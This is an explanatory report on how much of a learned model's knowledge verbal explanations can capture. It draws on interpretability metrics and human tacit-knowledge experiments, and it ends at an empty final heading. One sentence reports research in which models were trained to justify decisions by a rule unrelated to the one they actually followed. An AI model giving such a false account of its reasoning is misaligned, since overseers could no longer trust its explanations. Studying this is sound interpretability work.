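# How completely words can explain what a learned model does

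## What a complete verbal explanation would be

A verbal explanation of a machine-learning model describes in ordinary language how the model turns its inputs into its outputs. A training procedure produces the model from examples, rather than engineers writing it rule by rule, so people can run it without being able to state what it has learned. Researchers therefore write the explanation after training, or have another model write it. Its value depends on how much of the model's learned knowledge it includes.

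A case from creative writing shows the difficulty. Users of the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts post short stories and vote on them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on stories and votes to predict which ones readers favour. Given a favoured story and one that was not, the model picked the favoured one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used language models to write criteria, such as "micro-tension keeps pages turning", had a language model score every story on each criterion, and trained another model to combine the scores. That model ranked about 61% of pairs correctly with eight criteria and 66.5% with 144.

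Part of the missing accuracy does not matter, because the trained model also uses cues unrelated to a story's quality, and correcting for them lowers its accuracy from 79% towards 73%. A gap remains even then, so the model has learned something about what readers like that 144 written criteria do not convey. It is not obvious where that information was lost.

### Networks and language models

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The input, such as a picture or a passage of text, enters as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. This produces a new list, called the layer's activation for that input, which the next layer takes in. A neuron is a single position in that list, and a feature is a direction in the space of such lists that responds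 to some recognisable property of the input.

A training program sets the weights by comparing the network's output on an example with the desired output, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating this over many examples. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million weights in about 100 layers and uses about 10 billion operations to classify a single picture.

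A language model is a network that takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Repeating this step produces prose. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text and often continue on a smaller set of labelled examples, a stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can turn the model into a classifier. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how such a classifier gives each class a probability and picks the highest. Nobody has to state a rule at any stage. Whatever the network has learned about stories or spam is stored in its weights and reflected in its activations.

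### Complete, faithful, intelligible

An explanation is complete to the extent that it includes everything the system uses to produce the behaviour in question. It is faithful if what it says about how the system works is true, and intelligible if a reader can understand it. An explanation can have any two of these properties and lack the third.

Gilpin and colleagues point out that a network can always be explained completely by printing all its operations and parameters. At 500 numbers to a page, ResNet's weights alone would fill a hundred thousand pages. Every number would be correct, but nobody could learn from them how the network tells a dog from a wolf.

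An explanation can be faithful and easy to understand but still incomplete. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) gives the example of citing only a patient's cough to explain a diagnosis of pneumonia. This explanation is faithful if the diagnosing system did use the cough, but other diseases also cause coughs, so the system must have used something more.

A description can be readable and omit nothing but still be unfaithful. Suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of links and the sender's address. A description that lists both and adds a third test, for spelling mistakes, would be false. Worse cases are easy to build. *Pando* (2026) trained some models to justify each decision by a rule that shared no input fields with the rule they actually followed.

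Researchers use the term "completeness" in different ways. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) summarises a 2013 study of a recommendation system in which Todd Kulesza and colleagues distinguished soundness ("nothing but the truth") from completeness ("the whole truth") and found that completeness mattered for the accuracy of people's mental models. Gilpin and colleagues include accuracy in completeness. The word also has narrower technical uses. In work on circuits (small subnetworks that carry out one task), a circuit is complete if it contains every part of the network that the task relies on. In work on attribution (methods that divide a prediction among the inputs), completeness means that the shares add up to the output's change from a baseline. Classifiers built on named concepts have their own completeness score.

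An explanation can be complete only for a particular behaviour and range of inputs. An explanation of an email filter may cover everything that determines whether the filter blocks a message without covering how confident the filter is. It may also be accurate for English email but not for Portuguese.

Whether a verbal explanation is complete also depends on the reader. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that the best explanation depends on the concepts and expectations its interpreter brings, and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for the point about concepts. One model labelled texts by a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw the labelled texts and had to write the instruction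 that would produce those labels. The researchers then applied the original and reconstructed instructions to new texts and measured how well the labels matched. For 65 of 1,270 concepts, the match levelled off below a reference level set by simple mechanical rules, even as the models became more capable. These concepts tended to involve identity and social groups. Yet the researchers found published studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65, and people agreed moderately or well on 76% of those. The comparison is loose, because agreeing on labels is easier than reconstructing an instruction from examples, but it suggests that words that fail to convey a concept between two language models may still convey it between two people.

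### The recovered share

One way to measure an explanation's completeness without judging its prose is to give it to readers and see what they can then do. Asking them to state the rule would be a poor substitute. In an experiment reported in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only 14 of 51 people who had seen fully correct explanations of an AI's decisions could name the decision rule, and success at naming it diverged from success at predicting what the AI would decide.

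The recovered share is the reader's gain from the explanation, divided by the largest gain possible. Where the aim is to predict a model's outputs, it is

recovered share = (A_text − A_0) / (1 − A_0)

Here A_0 is the fraction of cases in which the reader agrees with the model before reading the explanation, and A_text is the fraction afterwards. If agreement rises from 60% to 90%, the reader has gained 30 points out of a possible 40, so the share is 0.75. A share of 0 means the text did not help, and a negative share means it misled the reader. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure normalized simulatability gain. The paper applies it to the explanations that 18 language models gave of their own answers, and reports shares between 0.11 and 0.37. It presents the share as a measure of faithfulness, though omissions can lower it as well as falsehoods.

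Where the aim is to perform a task as well as the full system does, the corresponding formula is

recovered share = (P_text − P_0) / (P_full − P_0)

with P_0 for the reader's performance without the explanation, P_text for performance with it and P_full for that of the system. In the story case P_full is 0.792 and P_text is 0.665. With chance, 0.5, as the starting point, the share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 0.57. Putting the corrected 0.73 in place of 0.792 and leaving the rest alone would raise it to about 0.72. Chance is a debatable starting point, since a language model that judges stories knows something about good stories before it sees any criteria, and the formula then credits the text with that knowledge.

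A reader can be as accurate as a classifier and still often disagree with it. If each answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly but they err on different questions, they agree on only 60%. The cases a model gets wrong are therefore a better test of whether a text has captured that model. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote fine-tuned text classifiers as short rules over variables that they read out of the activations and labelled with words. Across six yes-or-no tasks, rules with 16 variables matched 88.8% of the classifiers' decisions on average. Always giving the classifier's more common answer would have matched 50 to 57%, so the rules recovered between 0.74 and 0.78 of the possible improvement over that baseline. On the 281 test items where a classifier was wrong, the rules gave the same answer as the classifier only 66.2% of the time.

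The largest complication with this number is that it depends on what the reader already knows. The same text may take one reader from 60% to 90% accuracy and a better-informed reader from 80% to 90%. It closes 0.75 of the first reader's gap to perfect prediction, but only 0.5 of the second's. Training can have the same effect by making the model easier to predict without an explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained models to follow their own stated rules, and a predictor that never saw the rules improved from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the rules to explain.

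A reader may also ignore the text. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict a classifier's outputs from only a description of the task and the names of the classes. The classifier got half the test items wrong, so a reader who always gave the true answer would score 0.5. On several datasets the score exceeded 0.7, so the reader had reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes with no information about the classifier. Adding explanations changed the scores little, even when the explanations differed greatly in quality. For a classifier that sorted biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method's description of "dentist" listed dentistry and teeth, while another's listed professors and scholarship as evidence against that class. Both methods averaged 0.712. A low share may therefore mean that the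 text was uninformative, or that the reader solved the task directly without it.

Averages can also hide rare cases. If a fraud detector has a special trigger that affects one payment in 10,000, a description that omits the trigger can still have a share above 0.999, though the trigger may be exactly what an auditor wanted to know about. In a test by Mayne and colleagues, the average effect of explanations was positive for every model, but between 5 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. Their test questions also differed from the original question in at most two features (a patient's age and type of chest pain, for example), and a share measured on such similar inputs is weak evidence about inputs of a different sort.

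Even the best text may not reach a share of 1, because some models answer the same question differently at different times. Mayne and colleagues put the maximum at 0.78 for one model, Qwen3-32B.

### Rules and patterns

How much a text can explain depends heavily on the kind of knowledge. *Rule-Based Category Learning in Children* contrasts two kinds of category. In one, every object shares a property, such as being round, so one short sentence can describe the category completely. In the other, most of the objects are small, most are round and most are shiny, but no single property determines membership, and people may learn the category by associating features with responses. Knowledge is rule-like when it consists of a few rules that someone can list, and pattern-based when it consists of many graded, interacting cues learned from examples. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term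 tacit knowledge for knowledge that guides performance although its holder cannot fully state it. Much of it looks pattern-based.

There is no sharp line between a verbal explanation that people can use and one that they can't. With three cues, "at least two of small, round and shiny" is a usable rule. But a hundred cues that count separately need a hundred weights. If the effect of each cue may depend on one other, there are also 4,950 pairs to describe, and triples add another 161,700. Even if every item on such a list could be put into words, the list could still be useless to a human reader.

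### Four causes of loss

Access, vocabulary, length and use can each keep a recovered share below 1, and more than one may do so at once. This grouping is the report's own.

An explainer who lacks access to some knowledge cannot describe it, even if words for it exist. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), accounts that a language model drew from experts' conversations improved later responses more than the experts' own accounts of what they knew. The language model found words for knowledge that the experts had left out of their accounts.

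Vocabulary is inadequate when no word exists for the thing being described. Wittgenstein's example, which Spangher and colleagues use in their study of articulation limits, is the aroma of coffee. The same problem is less obvious in networks, because a label is easy to attach but may not fit. One J-Miner variable is named "amazing" but was active for a negative text that did not contain the word. Gao and colleagues caution that such names identify internal readouts and do not carry their ordinary meanings.

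The J-Miner rules best illustrate length as a cause. With one variable they matched 76.7% of decisions, with two they matched 81.1%, and they needed fourteen more to reach 88.8%. Longer explanations can also be harder for people to simulate accurately, as they were in an experiment on housing prices cited in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

An adequate explanation fails in use when the reader cannot apply it. The concept-passing experiments by Spangher and colleagues included mechanical rules such as "this text contains at least one question mark". Models with up to 3 billion parameters applied such rules no better than chance, even though the rules were adequately worded.

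For the stories on r/WritingPrompts, some of these causes look unlikely. Spangher and colleagues estimated that an unlimited supply of further criteria would raise ranking accuracy only from 66.5% to 66.8%. Better wording would add at most 5 points in any of their tasks, and a better judge at most about 3, but the gap is nearly 13 points. The remainder is not noise either, because accuracy rose to 77.3% when they added the part of the full model's score that the criteria could not reproduce. That leaves access and vocabulary, which are hard to tell apart here. Two human annotators looked at texts, from this and other tasks, that the full model rated much higher than the criteria did. They could often name what the texts shared, such as novelty or a twist, but often could not describe it further, which suggests a lack of vocabulary. However, the estimate for further criteria covers only the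 kind that the search methods tend to propose. A criterion that could be put into words but that no search would find would leave the same gap as one for which there are no words, and the researchers do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge.

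## Human skills that people perform better than they describe

In experiments on people, researchers can sometimes determine whether someone can't explain a skill because they don't know how they do it or because they lack the words. The researchers can question the person who has the skill, look for a rule themselves, and then give that rule to a beginner.

### Rules that experts had not stated

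Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but a rooster's comb appears only after about a month. Professional chick sexers therefore inspect the genital area of day-old chicks. They sort about 1,000 an hour with more than 98% accuracy, looking at each bird for about half a second. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports their claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide.

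Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule for telling the sexes apart by watching and interviewing Heimer Carlson, who had sexed some 55 million chicks over 50 years. They gave him 18 published pictures, half of each sex, and asked him to circle the part that indicated the chick's sex. He circled a swelling about the size of a pinhead, which sexers call the bead. The researchers compared the circled areas and saw that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They wrote a short instruction sheet that explained how to find the bead and described male beads as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and female beads as flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree.

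Thirty-six students and faculty members with no experience of the task sorted the 18 pictures twice, without learning which answers were right. About half spent a minute reading the sheet in between, and their accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84%. The others' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 54.1%. Five professional sexers, with 24 years of full-time work on average, scored 72% on the same pictures.

If the professionals' score counts as full performance, the recovered share is 23.5 / 11.5, or about 2. A share above 1 means the chosen ceiling was too low. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and on a live chick a sexer can vary the pressure on the bead to bring out its shape. After weighting each picture by how common its type is, Biederman and Shiffrar estimated accuracy at 89.8% for instructed novices, 84.1% for professionals and 65.3% for untrained novices.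 With these weighted scores and a ceiling of 98%, the accuracy on live birds, the share is about 0.75, though this compares pictures with birds.

The pattern of errors is better evidence that the sheet captured what the professionals do. Before instruction, the novices' accuracy on each picture correlated weakly with the professionals' (0.21, where 1 is a perfect match). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, so the novices now tended to fail on the same pictures as the professionals.

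Two features of the experiment probably make the words look more effective than they are. The sheet included sketches of typical beads, and no group received the text without them. The researchers had also found the contrast by studying the same 18 pictures on which they then tested it. The rule also doesn't cover the whole skill. The professionals said they had needed about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy but several years to learn all the rare types, in which the shape of the bead may not be apparent. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers identify the rare types by matching each bird to remembered instances, a part of the skill that the one-minute sheet does not cover.

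In *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (1980), Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of readable if-then rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. They obtained one set by questioning a plant pathologist. A computer program produced the other from a few hundred diagnosed cases, each described by 35 properties such as the time of year and the condition of the leaves. On several hundred further cases, the program's rules ranked the correct disease first about 98% of the time, and the pathologist's rules did so about 72% of the time. The pathologist's rules therefore achieved about 0.7 of the program's improvement over random guessing among the 15 diseases.

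A lack of vocabulary cannot explain the missing 26 points, because the program's rules were written in terms of ordinary symptoms. The public versions of the data are a less reliable basis for repeating the test. In *Soybean Disease Diagnosis* (1992), a correspondent told Michalski of differences between the 1980 paper, the files in a widely used data repository and another version that Michalski had supplied.

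In both cases there was a good rule that the experts had not stated, so a skill can sometimes be put into words even when the experts have not done so. But a rule can work well without being the one the expert uses. The matching errors suggest that the chick sexers did rely on the shape of the bead. The soybean rules are accurate, but the pathologist may have reached the same diagnoses in another way.

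### Giving one person's instructions to another

A yoked design measures what a practised person can pass on. It pairs that person with a newcomer, who receives the instructions and must perform the task from them, without the same training. William Stanley and colleagues used the design in 1989 with a simulated sugar factory. On each turn, participants chose one of 12 workforce levels and tried to keep sugar output, which also had 12 levels, at a target. In a second version they chose how friendly to be towards a simulated person, whose friendliness they had to keep at "very friendly". Slusarz and Sun (2001), in *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning*, give the equation behind both versions:

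P = 2W − P₁ + N

P is the new output, W is the participant's choice, P₁ is the previous output, and N is a random change of −1, 0 or +1. Because P depends on P₁, the same choice can lead to different results on different turns.

After every ten turns, Stanley's participants wrote complete instructions for the task. Dienes and Berry (1997) recount in *Implicit learning* that participants sometimes improved suddenly at the task, but their instructions did not become more useful at the same time. The instructions helped the yoked newcomers only if participants wrote them about four blocks, or 40 turns, after the improvement. Participants could apparently use what they had learned well before they could explain it.

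Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) had earlier found a similar gap by questioning participants directly. Practice improved their control of the factory, but many left the question about their method unanswered and protested that they could not put it into words. Others wrote only that they had increased or decreased the workforce to change the output. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) describe a comparable result in *Synthetic grammar learning*. People managing a simulated transport system learned to adjust the time between buses to reach a set number of passengers per bus, but they could not state how the two were related.

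A newcomer may also fail because even good instructions are hard to follow. One group in Stanley's experiment shows how large this problem can be. The researchers told these participants to choose the level halfway between the current output and the target. This rule is the exact solution of the equation, since setting P to the target T and ignoring the noise gives W = (T + P₁) / 2.

Even a person who followed the rule perfectly would sometimes miss. Participants could choose only whole levels, so when the halfway point fell between two levels, the expected output was one level off target. An output within one level of the target counted as a success, but on these turns the noise pushed the output out of that range a third of the time. Half of all turns are like this in the long run, so following the rule perfectly would succeed on about 8.3 turns in 10. No other strategy can do better, because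 doubling W always gives an even number and so the participant cannot control whether the next output is odd or even.

The table gives the average number of successes per ten turns reported by Slusarz and Sun. For the recovered shares, 0% is the average of the group that only practised, and 100% is 8.3 successes.

| What participants received or did | Sugar factory | Simulated person | Recovered shares |
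|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Practice only | 1.97 | 2.85 | – |
| Practice and writing instructions | 2.57 | 3.75 | – |
| Twelve examples of correct choices | 4.63 | 5.33 | 0.42 and 0.45 |
| The halfway rule | 4.00 | 5.91 | 0.32 and 0.56 |

One correct sentence therefore gave participants between a third and just over half of the possible gain. The sentence contained everything they needed, so the shortfall must come from how they used it. Perhaps some stopped trusting the rule when the noise made it seem to fail. A yoked newcomer's poor performance is thus weak evidence that the writer omitted something. Participants given the twelve examples did about as well as those given the rule, which suggests that people can improve at this task by remembering what worked in particular situations, without knowing the equation.

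A short hint can teach people something about this kind of task that practice does not. In an experiment Berry and Broadbent published in 1988, the simulated person's friendliness depended on either the participant's latest action or the one before it. After 20 turns, the researchers told some participants to search for the pattern. Searching improved performance when the response was immediate but worsened it when the response was delayed. After 20 more turns, the researchers told the same participants which of their actions mattered, and they then outperformed the comparison groups in both versions. Searching for the delayed relation had not been enough, even though the relation was easy to put into words.

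Slusarz and Sun built a computer model to explain how stated and unstated knowledge might combine in the factory task. One part is a neural network that learns from success and failure, and the other tests simple written rules. The model adds their recommendations, giving the network a weight of 0.8 and the rules 0.2. To imitate participants who wrote instructions, the researchers made the model discard weak rules sooner so that it tried more rules. This raised its score in the sugar task from about 2.3 to 3.0. The model shows that such a mixture could produce the human results. It is weaker evidence that people work this way, because the researchers chose which changes to the model represented each condition.

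### Letter strings and incomplete reports

Experiments on artificial grammars reduce the difficulty of following instructions. A finite-state grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. A string of letters is grammatical if a path along the arrows from the start to an exit spells it. Participants typically memorise some grammatical strings without knowing that there are rules, then judge whether new strings are grammatical. In Arthur Reber's 1967 experiment, they judged 69% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

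Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) also used the yoked design. Their participants studied strings, then judged new ones over 800 trials, learning after each trial whether they were right. After every ten trials they wrote instructions for someone who had not studied the strings. According to Dienes and Berry, the people who received the instructions performed well above chance and improved from block to block, as the writers did, but were always less accurate than the writers. The instructions therefore conveyed a substantial part of the skill, and more of it as the writers practised.

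Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991) replaced the human reader with a simulation. Participants studied strings for ten minutes, judged 100 new ones and then described their rules as fully as they could. They judged 63% of the new strings correctly, while the simulation, applying their stated rules directly, got 53% right. Guessing would give 50%, so the recovered share is 3 / 13, or about 0.23. The simulation could not get tired or forget a rule, so most of this loss comes from what the participants wrote. Both gains over guessing are small, though, so a change of a point or two in either would alter the share considerably.

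Computer simulations based on people's descriptions of a skill do not always perform worse than the people themselves. McGeorge and Burton (1989) turned participants' descriptions of how they controlled a process into computer procedures where they could. About a third of the participants had described methods that performed at least as well as they had. A group average can therefore hide people whose descriptions were complete enough to match their performance.

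David Shanks and Mark St. John (1994) objected that many experiments had tested people's reports less thoroughly than their skills. They argued that before calling knowledge unconscious, researchers need a test of report that covers the knowledge that actually produces the performance and is sensitive enough to detect all of the relevant conscious knowledge. An open-ended question can fail to meet both requirements. Suppose someone judges strings by remembering that T often comes before P but rarely before X. When asked for "the rules", they cannot state the grammar, because they never learned it, and they may not think of every letter pair.

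People reveal more when asked about particular strings than when asked for an open report. Dulany and colleagues (1984) asked participants to mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong. For every marked part, the researchers calculated how often strings containing it belonged to the category that the participant had chosen for them. The average of these figures predicted each participant's accuracy without detectable error. Perruchet and Pacteau found that ratings of isolated letter pairs also predicted how well people classified whole strings. If this kind of knowledge explains the skill, it can be described in terms of letters, and open reports are incomplete partly because people have many weakly held facts to recall.

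That explanation is incomplete. A participant may mark a fragment because the whole string feels right, so the mark may not show what caused the judgement. People also learn more than letter pairs. Dienes and Berry describe experiments in which people who had studied whole strings could apply their knowledge to new sets of symbols, while people who had studied only pairs could not.

Chan (1992) made the strings harder to describe by replacing letters with graphic symbols that people had no ready names for. When asked about pairs and sequences, participants showed knowledge only of the beginnings and ends of strings, although their judgements also depended on the middle. They may have lacked the vocabulary to describe what they knew, or they may have learned some property of the whole string, such as symmetry, that questions about its parts would miss.

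Dienes and Berry accept that studies using ordinary letter strings have not convincingly shown knowledge that careful questioning cannot reveal. They propose a weaker standard based on whether people know that they know something. In one of their examples, participants who believed they were guessing still judged strings correctly well above chance, and about a third of all responses could count as implicit by that standard. This matters for written instructions because someone who mistakes a correct judgement for a guess has little reason to explain it.

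Later work has tried to show the same thing in individuals. Sanchez, Gobel and Reber, in *Performing the unexplainable*, point out that most studies find small effects that are reliable only across groups, so it is hard to be certain that a particular person with poor explicit memory has learned anything. They modified a standard reaction task with a hidden sequence and report that individuals without explicit knowledge reliably learned the sequence. This addresses the problem of small effects, but any such claim still depends on whether the memory test was sensitive enough to detect explicit knowledge.

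### Categories with no convenient rule

With letter strings, researchers have to work out afterwards what people learned. F. Gregory Ashby, W. Todd Maddox and their colleagues instead designed what they call information-integration categories, for which the best rule is known but hard to put into words. A participant might see lines that differ in length and tilt, one at a time, and learn from feedback which belong to category A. Neither length nor tilt alone is enough to decide, because the best rule puts a line in A if it is long relative to its tilt.

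English has words for length and tilt but no everyday unit for comparing them, so "longer than it is steep" does not tell a reader what to do. A researcher with measurements could write a complete rule, for example that the length in millimetres must exceed the angle in degrees, but a participant looking at a screen for a second could not apply it accurately. The rule is therefore hard both to express in everyday words and to use, even though it fits on one line of mathematics.

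Suppose that both properties run evenly from 0 to 1 and that a line belongs to A when its length exceeds its tilt. The best rule about length alone, "A if the length is above one half", classifies 75% of lines correctly. A reader can do better with separate instructions for flat and steep lines. If the tilt is below one half, the length must exceed one quarter, and otherwise it must exceed three quarters. This gives 87.5%. With n such clauses, the proportion of errors is

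error = 1 / (4n)

Ten clauses bring accuracy to 97.5%, but halving the error always requires twice as many clauses. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1, one clause reaches 0.5, two reach 0.75 and ten reach 0.95, provided that the reader can judge the thresholds exactly. A longer description can therefore come as close to the rule as one likes, but its distinctions soon become too fine to judge by eye.

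The chick's bead is easier to explain because convex and concave shapes differ in kind. Biederman and Shiffrar note that people readily see such differences from almost any viewpoint but judge length or degree of curvature slowly and inaccurately. They also give a one-sentence rule that perfectly sorts a set of seven tank drawings: if the rear of the turret is completely curved, without notches, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. A skill that relies on a difference in kind may look as mysterious as one that relies on judging degree, but only the first has a short rule that a beginner can use.

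Ashby and Maddox take their results as evidence that people have separate systems for learning rules and for learning combinations of cues. In an experiment with Corey Bohil (2003), delaying feedback by a few seconds harmed learning of information-integration categories but had little effect on learning of categories with a simple rule. Ben Newell, John Dunn and Michael Kalish (2011) argued that a single system could account for such differences. This dispute is about how people learn the categories. Information-integration categories would be hard to describe even if there were only one system, because the difficulty comes from how the researchers built them.

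### When describing a skill changes it

Putting knowledge into words can change it, although the experiments so far assume that it doesn't. Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a video of a bank robbery, then had some of them describe the robber's face and others do an unrelated task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

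In 2014, Alogna and colleagues published a replication by about thirty laboratories, which confirmed the effect but found that its size depended on timing. People who described the robber straight after the video were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than people who did not describe him. The difference was 16 points when they wrote the description 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up. The experiments show that a witness's later performance may understate what the witness knew before describing the face. They do not show how much information about the face the descriptions contained, because nobody else tried to identify the robber from them.

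The evidence from problem solving is less settled. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, interrupted people working on insight problems, where the solution tends to come suddenly once the solver sees the problem differently. Those who described their strategies during the interruption solved fewer problems than those who did something unrelated. The finding suggested that insight depends on processes that verbal description disrupts.

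*Verbalization and problem solving* reports a later test in which 40 people worked in silence and 40 spoke their thoughts aloud. Speaking did more harm on spatial problems than on verbal ones, but had no special effect on insight problems. The earlier study had people look back on their strategies instead of voicing their thoughts as they had them, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, again report different effects for insight and non-insight problems. The harm to spatial problems is easier to explain, because the solver has to put into words something that is not already verbal.

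Describing a skill can also improve it. In Stanley's process control experiment, participants who stopped every ten turns to write instructions controlled both systems better than those who only practised. Writing may have helped them notice relations they would otherwise have missed. Because asking for a report may change the performance that researchers want to explain, a comparison of people's skill with their reports should include a group that makes no report.

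### Plausible reasons and actual causes

Even a fluent and confident explanation of a decision may not describe its cause. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause it. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it.

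To support their argument, Nisbett and Wilson described an experiment to people who had not taken part and asked what would influence someone in that situation. These outsiders' guesses closely resembled the participants' reports about themselves, including where both were wrong. A report that outsiders could have guessed adds nothing to what they would have predicted, even when it is true.

The stocking study is weak evidence about any one shopper, because the preference for the right-hand pair appears only across many shoppers' choices, and each shopper made one. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that participants in such experiments could not be expected to report an influence visible only in a comparison they never saw. A shopper who denied the influence of position may also have been right, since some would have chosen the same pair in any arrangement.

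In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) tried to specify when people's reports of their own thinking can be trusted. On their account, people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory, which holds what a person has in mind at the moment. Such reports should be accurate, though often incomplete, because people cannot report a process that never passes through short-term memory. Asking people for their reasons is riskier, because they then search for information they did not attend to at the time and may fill the gap by inference.

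The two positions are closer than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people why they had done something, while Ericsson and Simon trusted reports of what people were thinking while they did it. The chick sexers illustrate the difference. They said they looked at the bead, and some accurately described males as "round" and females as "pointy". They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results, and none recalled seeing simple diagrams of the two shapes during training. Their reports contained most of the rule, but nobody had turned it into instructions a novice could follow in a minute until Biederman and Shiffrar compared the pictures.

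## Whether learned knowledge can be impossible to state: a small arithmetic network

Biederman and Shiffrar needed only a short instruction sheet to convey much of what chick sexers had spent months learning. Polanyi thought that words would always leave something out. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts his best-known example, face recognition. People can pick a familiar face out of a thousand but usually cannot say how they do it. A police Identikit, a stock of drawn noses, mouths and hairlines, lets a witness assemble a likeness. It works only because the witness can match each drawing against the face she remembers, and she cannot explain how she does the matching. Polanyi concluded in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He later wrote that "all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge", because someone still has to understand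 and apply even a written rule.

The example leaves open why the witness cannot explain herself. The sociologist Harry Collins (2010) divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why it is unstated. Relational tacit knowledge could be made explicit but has not been, for instance because nobody has asked. The rule about the chick's bead fits this description. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body. Collins thought that physics could explain cycling completely, and that a machine could calculate fast enough to use the explanation but a rider could not. Collective tacit knowledge exists in the life of a society, and Collins saw no prospect of making it explicit in the foreseeable future.

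### The argument from continuous coupling

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, rejects Collins's account of bodily skill and defends a stronger claim about language models. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese book *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones. That depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has just applied, which depended on the previous angle of his wrist. Cheng thinks such knowledge is impossible to write down, however much time and paper the writer has. His argument can take this form:

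1. In a skill like Ding's, many quantities vary continuously, and the best value of each depends on all the others.
2. The parameters of a language model influence one another in the same way.
3. People can explain things only with discrete tools, among which Cheng counts language, logic and mathematical formulas.
4. Discrete rules cannot capture continuously coupled quantities, no matter how many rules there are.
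5. So nobody can state completely what Ding knows or what a language model has learned.

The argument's weak point is its fourth premise. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet it makes each planet's acceleration depend on the continuously changing positions of all the others. If a formula counts as a discrete rule, as the third premise implies, the fourth premise is false. Cheng could reply that by "rules" he means if-then rules with fixed categories, which would make the premise more plausible. A finite list of such rules could approach the boundary of the tilted-line categories in the previous section but never match it. But the conclusion would then apply only to lists of that kind, and an explanation in words may also contain a formula.

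Cheng's other argument relies on history. In the 1980s, engineers interviewed specialists and turned their answers into programs of if-then rules, called expert systems. Cheng reasons that a full explanation of a language model would be a set of readable rules, and therefore an expert system. Since expert systems have proved weaker than language models, he concludes that no such explanation exists. But the rule sets that proved weaker were the ones people wrote. A rule set extracted from a trained model could be much larger and better, just as the soybean program's rules outperformed the pathologist's. The argument would also show at most that any explanation leaves something out, not that the missing part is the valuable part, which is Cheng's main thesis.

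### Tacit knowledge with a describable cause

Knowledge can also be tacit in a sense that leaves open whether anyone can state it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes this sense from the philosopher Martin Davies (1990), who placed it between having a rule explicitly and merely conforming to it. A program has a rule explicitly if the rule is written in its code or database. A system merely conforms to a rule if its outputs fit the rule, but many other rules may fit them equally well. For Davies, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when no part of the system spells the rule out, yet the rule describes an internal structure that causes the behaviour.

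Davies set three conditions. The system's inputs and outputs must represent something. Inputs that belong together in meaning, such as different questions about where the Eiffel Tower is, must produce their outputs through a common internal cause. These inputs must also share some property that triggers this cause. Davies denied that neural networks with distributed representations meet the last condition, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. For example, the activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee".

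Budding answers that similar activations are enough. Language models represent words of similar meaning with similar activations, and so can process them in similar ways. She cites an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city. The edit also changed the model's answers to prompts that were worded differently. If the model had stored every sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one answer. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

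Her account separates knowledge that takes work to find from knowledge that has no description even in principle, and only the second kind would support Cheng's claim. Budding adds that whether a structure has a description depends on the vocabulary, since something without an everyday name may have a technical one. Researchers can check this on a network small enough to take apart.

### How the network adds

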